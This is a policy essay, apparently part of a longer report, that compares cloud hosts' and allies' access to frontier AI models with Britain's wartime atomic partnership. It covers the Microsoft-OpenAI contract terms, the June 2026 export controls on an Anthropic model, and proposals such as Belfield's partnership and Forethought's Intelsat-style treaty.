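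Microsoft got better terms in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft supported the change and took a stake of about 27 per cent. OpenAI (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover models made after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".

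The two companies treated research separately, defining it as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft's rights to these methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft therefore had a firmer right to the product than to the knowledge behind it. Britain was in the reverse position in 1945, because its scientists had helped to design a bomb but it had no bomb of its own.

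The panel improved on the Combined Policy Committee, whose members represented the governments in dispute. But as OpenAI described the arrangement, the panel checks a declaration that OpenAI has already made. The announcement does not mention any way for Microsoft to ask the panel for a ruling, or how the companies would choose its members.

### What changed in 2026

Amazon complicated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in February 2026 by planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February, Microsoft said that it still had its exclusive licence and that the deal changed nothing.

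The exclusive licence lasted another two months. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner and keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies could license them too. According to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thought the company did not need exclusivity to keep using OpenAI's technology in its own products. This is true, but the technology gives Microsoft less of an advantage if competitors can also license it.

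OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20 per cent. The companies capped the total but did not publish the cap, which PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts at $38 billion.

The programmer Simon Willison noticed that in February the two companies had said their definition of AGI and their process for recognising it were unchanged. Willison (2026) read the new phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reported the change the same way.

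They are right about the payments, which no longer stop when OpenAI reaches AGI. It is less clear whether they are right about research, because the April announcement mentions neither research methods nor the expert panel. If the October terms on research still apply, a verified declaration of AGI would end Microsoft's access to those methods.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
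| Models and products | Rights until 2030 | Rights until 2032, including after AGI | Rights until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Not listed separately | Rights until verified AGI or 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until 2030 | Until verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Until 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a cap |
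| Other clouds | Azure only for software access | Some exceptions, including US national security customers | Any cloud |

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic has more than one partner, and the public terms mostly concern money and computers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in it since 2023, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. Anthropic has promised to spend $100 billion on AWS, according to the Miami Herald. Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips.

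Neither Amazon nor Google appears to have a licence like Microsoft's. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, a service it runs on its own computers, but this makes it more of a retailer than a co-owner. Google has no votes, which shows that a company can own a large part of a developer and have no formal say in what the developer does.

Microsoft also sells Anthropic's models. Virtualization Review (2026) explains that the models run in Azure while Anthropic remains responsible for processing customers' data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, AWS had to pass information to Anthropic as a condition of selling the model. AWS told customers that to use it they had to let Bedrock keep their data and share it with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention so that it could look for misuse.

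When Anthropic released the first Mythos model in April 2026, Amazon and Microsoft, which host its models, were among the twelve American companies that could use it to find weaknesses in their own software. Allied governments wanted access too. The two companies got it because so many other organisations depend on their systems, and they would probably have had a good claim to it without owning any shares in Anthropic.

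### The cloud platforms in June 2026

Amazon also had a kind of influence in Washington that no ally had. Its researchers found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the flaw during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyberattack capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

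The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order the next day. It is unclear whether Jassy expected anything so drastic. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, described him as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. Amazon could get a warning to the Treasury Secretary within hours, but it does not seem to have had any control over what the government did with it. As a result, Amazon lost a new product, and a company it partly owned was in trouble just before a planned sale of shares.

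The cloud companies could not keep the model running even though they owned the computers. That evening AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) lists the notice as a minor outage. GitHub, a Microsoft company which makes the coding tool Copilot, suspended Fable 5 the same day and apologised for the disruption (GitHub, 2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry service also lost Fable 5, and that sessions already under way began to fail.

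The government had written to Anthropic, and AWS acted because Anthropic asked it to. AWS might have been able to keep the model running for Americans, but only by selling Anthropic's product against Anthropic's wishes. AWS could not identify foreigners any better than Anthropic could, and it would also have risked the civil and criminal penalties mentioned in the Commerce Department's letter.

If the order had concerned an OpenAI model, Microsoft would have had a stronger contractual position, because it has its own licence and might not have had to stop when OpenAI asked. The Commerce Department could have dealt with that by sending Microsoft a letter too.

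When the controls ended, Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's own services, on 1 July, while AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft customers were to get it back "as quickly as possible", according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The delay was short on AWS at least, since Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working there the same day.

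### Microsoft's promise to Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already promised that if any government ordered the company to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. Microsoft committed to writing this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if necessary.

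This promise is better than most that Britain received in the 1940s, because it is public and a customer can enforce a contract. But even if Microsoft fought an order as promised, it would presumably have to obey while the case went on unless a judge suspended the order. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, which is very little time for a lawsuit.

The promise also did not obviously apply in June 2026. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop exporting two models but had taken no action against Microsoft's European data centres. A ministry in Berlin that used Fable 5 through Azure lost access to it even though Microsoft had broken no promise. The Swiss backup would probably not have helped, since a copy of Microsoft's own code need not include another company's model weights.

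Microsoft has since made European customers a more useful offer, telling investors in July 2026 that it would bring models from Mistral, a French developer, to its Sovereign Cloud. Customers can run these models on computers they control, with no outside connection if they wish. A customer that does this has the models themselves, so no one in Washington can switch them off remotely. But European governments were asking for different models in June.

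### A model that nobody sells

Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5 by using the model, much as any other customer could have. A cloud host would find it much harder to learn about a model the developer did not release.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 AI chips for 90 days to train a model, then keeps 30,000 of them to run the model for its own researchers. The host bills the developer for 216 million chip-hours of training. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the host also sees the site draw 150 megawatts during training and 45 megawatts afterwards.

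The host can learn a little more from data traffic. A model on public sale receives questions and sends answers all day, with peaks in working hours. A model that only the developer's researchers use can keep thousands of chips busy while sending very little data outside the building. But this pattern is weak evidence of internal use, because training can look much the same. In reinforcement learning, a common part of training, the model produces enormous numbers of answers for a program to score, and few of these need to leave the data centre.

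The host cannot tell from any of this what the model can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability, because so much depends on the methods. During the war, the Tennessee Valley Authority could measure the electricity it supplied to Oak Ridge, but it could not work out from that how much uranium-235 the plants had produced or how close the Army was to a bomb.

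A host could in principle inspect the weights, since they are on its machines. The developer can make this difficult by encrypting them, and their contract would normally forbid it. A host found to have inspected them would also lose the trust of its other customers and drive them away. Amazon and Google have no licence like Microsoft's, so they would have little recourse if Anthropic declined to tell them about a model.

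Whether Microsoft's licence covers an unreleased OpenAI model depends on two awkward sentences in the October 2025 announcement. One counts "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so Microsoft's rights to them end in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI. The other says that "beyond that" research excludes model weights, architecture and the code that runs a model, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to those. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that the line between the two categories is unclear. The most natural reading is that a model kept for internal use counts as research, and so do its weights.

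On that reading, OpenAI has a good deal of control over what Microsoft gets. Suppose that in 2028 it trains a model it believes to be AGI:

- If it sells the model, Microsoft can use it until 2032.
- If it keeps the model for its own researchers, declares AGI and convinces the panel, Microsoft's right to the model ends.
- If it keeps the model and declares nothing, Microsoft's right lasts until 2030, but Microsoft has to know that the model exists before it can ask for it.

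The last case is the most worrying for Microsoft, because neither the October nor the April announcement mentions a duty to tell it about unreleased models. The full contract may contain one, and Microsoft's engineers work closely enough with OpenAI's that they would probably hear about such models. Microsoft could also argue that the licence it announced in April includes unreleased models, since it covers "models and products".

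A government order could override all of this. If the Commerce Department put the model under export controls like those of June 2026, Microsoft's foreign staff could not use it without a licence. Microsoft has 102,000 of its 223,000 employees outside the United States, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). If the government classified the work, only people with security clearance could see it, whatever the contract said. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president require companies to fill certain government orders first, and protects them from paying damages for contracts they break by complying.

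Secrecy would make such an order hard to resist. The Commerce Department can privately send one company a letter like the one in June, and in some investigations American law already lets the government bar a provider from telling a customer that it has handed over their data. A developer under a similar order might be unable to tell its host why it had stopped sharing research, and the host could hardly sue over a model it did not know about.

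### Whether a host is safer than Britain was

People usually think a host is safe from exclusion because the developer cannot run without it. This is stronger leverage than Britain had with its uranium, because the Americans could use the ore without British help once it had crossed the Atlantic. A developer needs computing power every hour and cannot stockpile it. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* recounts that OpenAI acknowledged this dependence, telling investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership. The warning was true, though it was probably also a standard legal disclosure, as an OpenAI spokesperson said.

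A host can also go to court. Attlee had no judge who could rule on what "full and effective cooperation" meant, but Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies with a detailed contract. A change of chief executive would not release OpenAI from it.

However, a developer can look for other hosts, and OpenAI has done so quickly. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but in the same agreement Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI has also turned to Amazon for capacity and, according to B2B News (2026), to CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Oracle. It is a partner in Stargate, a project to build new data centres.

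Switching cloud providers takes time, because large data centres take years to build and engineers have to adapt their software to a different company's chips. Microsoft could therefore do OpenAI great harm by cutting it off now, but the threat will be weaker in a few years.

Microsoft would also suffer if it carried out the threat. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7 per cent of its total, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports another $10 billion in the following quarter, nearly 11 per cent of the total. Microsoft's AI business depends far more on OpenAI, which reportedly accounts for about 70 per cent of its revenue, according to The Decoder. Much of this money is what OpenAI pays for computing, as The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* points out, so Microsoft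 would lose it by switching off the machines. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so carrying out the threat would damage its own investment.

Microsoft has responded much as Britain did, by working on the technology itself. The October 2025 agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but limited the computing power it could use for this if it relied on OpenAI's technology before AGI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was building frontier models in-house by June 2026. It has also been putting its own models into its Office products. But it still depends on OpenAI for some of its own work. Jay Parikh, who runs one of its engineering groups, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default when writing code with Copilot, partly because Microsoft gets better value from models it has rights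 to.

A host is therefore much safer than Britain was if the developer changes its mind, because it has a contract it can enforce in court and supplies something the developer needs every day. It is not much safer against the US government, which can give orders to both companies. In June 2026, Amazon's investment and data centres did not keep Fable 5 available to any customer.

A government that took over an AI project might also distrust its cloud provider for commercial reasons, as American officials distrusted ICI in 1943. It would have similar grounds to suspect Microsoft, which named OpenAI as a competitor in 2024 and now builds rival models. Officials would need to keep using Microsoft's data centres, but they could refuse to let its researchers learn how the model worked.

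## Agreements proposed for sharing an AI project with allies

The US government can override a supplier's contracts, so an ally that wants reliable access to American AI also needs a promise from the government itself. Researchers have proposed several forms of this promise, and some use the wartime atomic partnership as a model or a warning.

### Four conditions for a lasting partnership

A lasting partnership needs the approval of Congress. The senators who wrote the McMahon Act did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain, so they had no reason to protect it. Allied access to AI in 2026 has an even weaker basis than an executive agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute regained early access to American models in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports, but only because the administration changed its mind, and it could do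 so again. Approval by Congress would not fully guarantee access either, since a later statute can override a treaty. Congress may also refuse to approve the clauses an ally most wants, and Vandenberg would hardly have voted for the British veto. Even so, access approved by Congress would be harder to withdraw, because repeal takes a vote in both houses, while the Commerce Secretary can end the current access by letter.

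The partners also need to write down how long the agreement lasts and how either can leave. The Quebec Agreement left "fruition" undefined, which later let American officials treat the duty to share as finished. A fixed notice period is a problem because AI changes so quickly. If the leader gives a year's notice and stops sharing new models at once, the partner ends the year with an obsolete one. A president who believes a model is dangerous will also not wait a year. A better clause might allow an emergency suspension that lapses after a week or two unless both governments renew it. It would also state what the partner keeps if the agreement ends.

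The exchange has to cover engineering and the finished product as well as science. In 1946 Truman was willing to share basic science, but Attlee wanted the designs of atomic plants. In AI, the engineering is the methods for training a frontier model, and the product is the model's weights. These are also what a spy would most like to steal, and nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has leaked. This gives the leading country a serious reason to refuse, which proposals to share weights have to address.

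Finally, the partner has to keep something the leader needs. Britain gave up its uranium in 1948 before securing the information it wanted. However, a partner may be unable to use its leverage without hurting itself. Britain relied on the American bombs that its uranium helped to make, and a country that makes chips for American AI may rely on American forces for its defence.

### A pact on the Quebec model

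Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would take charge of developing advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He wanted a tight alliance of democracies to support the project, and suggested that it "might look like the Quebec Agreement". The alliance would include Britain because of London-based Google DeepMind; Japan and South Korea because of their part in making chips; and other democratic allies because of their industry. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

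Aschenbrenner summarises the promises about the bomb's use fairly, but he presents the Quebec Agreement as a success and does not mention the limits on exchange, the McMahon Act or the end of the consent clause in 1948. He hopes allies would provide "helpful checks and balances" on how the United States used superintelligence. The consent clause formally gave Britain such a check, and Britain agreed the only time the Americans asked for its consent.

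He does avoid one of Roosevelt's mistakes. In a note he points out that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, says the new project probably should not repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm its main officials. He gives few details about the alliance itself. He wants the big computer clusters kept in the United States under heavy guard, so the Americans would hold the model weights, and a government chain of command would decide on their use. He does not discuss what an ally could do if it were shut out. By the end of 2026 the White House was helping to decide who received new models, but it had not merged the companies or formed the alliance.

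### Membership of an American-led project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a more detailed plan for a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. The plan is based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that pay more get more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. The computers would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would guard them.

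Belfield thinks voting by member states is unlikely because the Americans would not risk gridlock or being outvoted. The United States would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object and, if that failed, leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit.

Allies might use the project's models in two ways. Users could send questions to the central computers, but the United States would then hold the only weights and could cut anyone off. Or the project could send the weights securely to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model and run it locally. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations abroad. The second arrangement is much better for allies, because an ally shut out of the project would keep the last model it received.

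The threat to leave would give allies some leverage because they control much of what the project needs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes essential chip-making machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. If the Americans insisted on working alone, these countries could in principle pool their resources in a rival project. Belfield admits this is a second-best option and that the East Asian members might not dare to join it, since they depend on the United States for protection against China.

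His plan to build in stages helps the allies somewhat. The partners would decide on a new cluster every year or two, and each cluster would need new chips, so the allies' leverage would last beyond one delivery. But he would also let the project buy the best chips first, perhaps exclusively, and a member that left might have trouble buying any for itself.

Belfield writes that Britain and Canada had no part in the Manhattan Project's decisions and that the Americans denied them the bomb after the war. This overlooks the Combined Policy Committee and Britain's formal right of consent, though he is nearly right, since neither counted for much in practice. Despite citing this precedent, he proposes only consultation, which is less than Churchill obtained at Quebec.

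The most complete proposal for giving allies real power is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The note's author expects many details to be wrong but wanted a plan concrete enough to criticise.

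Votes would be allocated in proportion to shares. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, with the rest reserved for other countries and investors. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block a deployment. The United States and all eight allies would together hold 67 per cent of all the shares, barely enough for the required two-thirds of the votes.

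The plan also gives allies physical means of enforcing these rules and stopping the Americans if they tried to seize the project. Britain lacked such means in 1945. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

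This might not work as well as it sounds, because a model has to be decrypted while it runs, and soldiers who controlled a data centre in Texas might disable the switch before anyone in London could use it. They would still have to break a treaty openly and by force, which is much harder than leaving a telegram unanswered.

The draft treaty handles its own duration better than the Quebec Agreement did. Its terms are interim, and the members would agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If it were unclear whether AGI had been achieved, an expert committee would decide.

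In return, allies would promise not to train models using more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations outside the project without its approval, and the project could change that threshold. Britain regained access in 1958 partly because it had built its own bombs, but an ally that signed this treaty would have no comparable programme to fall back on.

It is also hard to see why the United States would sign. Forethought lists shared costs, foreign talent and a secure chip supply as incentives, and suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. It also argues that American leaders would be more willing to agree if they expected AI to start improving itself very quickly. But the same expectation might also make them more anxious to keep control, and a president who felt that way seems unlikely to let four allies stop a deployment.

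### Smaller requests

Other proposals are more modest and more likely to succeed. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, proposed giving Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, access to the supercomputers of the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements to work on Genesis with 24 organisations, all of them American.

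Sofi proposed that Congress require the department to offer allied governments the type of research agreement it already uses with companies. The department would approve work on defence priorities in advance and consider exploratory research case by case. An Australian model trained on the navy's sonar recordings would belong to Australia, with technical safeguards to keep the Americans from using it without permission. Its weights would still be on American computers during training, so Australia would need a copy at home in case the Americans cut off access. The agreements would have termination clauses, but Sofi does not say what an ally would be entitled to take with it when an agreement ended.

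Part of this complaint is now out of date. On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that Japan would become the first foreign partner in Genesis (*United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, 2026). Each country plans to spend $500 million over five years, and eleven joint teams will use American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. Each country is to give the other's researchers the same permissions as its own, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026), though officials had not settled how to share important data. More allies were expected to join later in the year.

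Japan's deal is good by the standards of the 1940s, because Japan brings money and a large computer of its own. But the funding depends on future appropriations, so Congress could end the arrangement by withholding them. The deal covers scientific research and does not guarantee access to commercial frontier models. Eight days after the announcement, the Commerce Department cut off all foreign users of Fable 5, including Japanese users.

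Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, addressed that problem in July in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*. He wanted Canada to use its trade negotiations with the United States to obtain a legal assurance that Canadian firms would face the same security requirements as American ones and would not be excluded because of their nationality. If that failed, he would accept priority over other allies.

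Under Geist's plan, American companies would keep the weights, and Canada would have no say over how anyone used them. Congress votes on trade agreements, and they usually include a dispute procedure, which Canada could use on behalf of a Canadian firm. But they also usually let governments make exceptions for national security, the reason the Commerce Department gave in June. Canada would need a narrower exception for AI, and it would be asking for one just after the United States declined to renew the existing agreement.

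G7 leaders discussed a similar arrangement in June 2026, when they considered giving "trusted partners" access to US AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Such a group might be hard to hold together, as Geist's fallback shows, because getting access before other allies is valuable only if those allies have to wait.

### Allied models built without the United States

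If American promises are unreliable, allies could build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle-sized powers must otherwise either use American or Chinese models and risk being cut off, or avoid them and fall behind.

No such country can comfortably pay for a frontier programme alone. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the largest cluster will cost more than $20 billion. A developer must also pay for many experiments. In the database the blueprint uses, the other G7 countries together had about a fourteenth of the United States' computing power in October 2025. The blueprint suggests that five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, and research that needs less computing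 could narrow the gap.

They are also optimistic about staffing, pointing out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 presumably work in America now, so the partnership would have to offer good salaries and interesting work to recruit them.

The members would decide for themselves how to use the models. The founders would also choose whether to license the weights to each country, run the models centrally or publish them. Licensing would protect a member best in a dispute, because that member would have its own copy of the weights. One large weakness, acknowledged in the plan's notes, is that the partnership would still rely on chips sold mostly by American companies. The US government could therefore make the next model very difficult to train, although it could not switch off the finished one.

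The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model. It says that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested in their own AI, but none has matched the leading American or Chinese models. Second-best models are a particular problem in national security, where a defender may have to find a software flaw before an attacker with a better model does. The centre recommends that Australia spend its money on minerals, data centres and specialised data, and press Washington for priority access. Australia could also offer its AI Safety Institute's help in judging whether a model's safeguards had really failed.

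This is a strong argument against a purely Australian model but a weaker one against a joint model, because its examples of failure were national efforts and the blueprint is meant to prevent six countries from duplicating work. Priority access would also leave Australia relying on American goodwill, although Australian minerals and data centres might give Washington a reason to maintain it.

In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern propose that Britain and Canada work together on putting AI to use, with shared purchasing, testing and standards. They doubt that most users need the best model, since a hospital or shipyard may gain more from a good model that fits its work than from a slightly better one. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and shipyards but less so for cyber defence, and the two countries would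 still need access to a good model.

The table tests the proposals against the four conditions.

| Proposal | Approval by Congress | Duration and exit | Engineering and product | What the ally keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's pact | Congress involved, terms unclear | Not set out | Pooled effort, terms unclear | Chip supply and DeepMind's talent |
| Belfield's partnership | Congressional oversight, but no treaty specified | Members may withdraw | Use of models, possibly weights | Chips, talent and energy |
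| Intelsat for AGI | By treaty | Interim terms with a deadline | Jointly owned models and encrypted weights | Parts of the weights and shutdown switches, but no frontier programme |
| Genesis for AUKUS | Congress would order access | Termination clauses | Computing power | Its own data and models |
| Trade assurance for Canada | Through a trade agreement | Set by the trade agreement | Use of models | Existing defence and intelligence ties |
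| Allied project without the US | Not needed | Left to the founders | Both, shared among members | Its own models, but dependent on American chips |

Only the Intelsat plan seriously addresses all four, and it would require the most from Washington. The proposals that an American president might accept now give allies access to computers or finished models but leave the training methods with American companies.

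### The case against sharing

The oldest objection is that more partners mean more leaks. Belfield says Klaus Fuchs haunts the subject, and Forethought accepts that more participants could make information harder to protect. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that under his plan American agencies would guard the computers and vet the staff. He also argues that private companies are a poor standard of comparison. In 2024, none of them met the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, the third of five proposed by the research organisation RAND.

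The reply is convincing while the weights stay in one American building, but much less so once licensed bodies in a dozen countries hold them, because a thief needs to succeed only at the least careful one. Allies therefore have to choose how much security to give up for protection against being cut off. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders is meant to avoid that choice, but the note proposes it only "if technically feasible".

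Joint projects can also be slow. The F-35 programme, which Belfield takes as his model, is notorious for delays and overspending. If a rival were close behind, the allies could lose their lead during months of negotiation over a deployment. Belfield would leave the decisions to Washington, while Forethought would require wide agreement only for major ones. Both add that a project combining the allies' chips and talent would be further ahead, so it could take more time. Some delay is unavoidable if allies are to have a real say and not just a right to be informed, because they must be able to hold up some decisions.

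The last worry is that sharing would give more people access to a dangerous capability. A licensed agency might retrain a model to remove its safeguards, or copy it for someone else. Belfield proposes that inspectors monitor the agencies, as they monitor nuclear fuel. The comparison is not very reassuring, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

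But refusing to share can spread the capability too, as it did when Britain built its own bomb. An ally that cannot rely on American models has a similar reason to train its own or use Chinese ones, and the United States would have no control over the safeguards on either. Aschenbrenner and Forethought propose sharing the benefits partly to persuade other countries not to start competing projects. This depends on those countries believing that the United States will keep its promises, and the order of June 2026 made that harder to believe.
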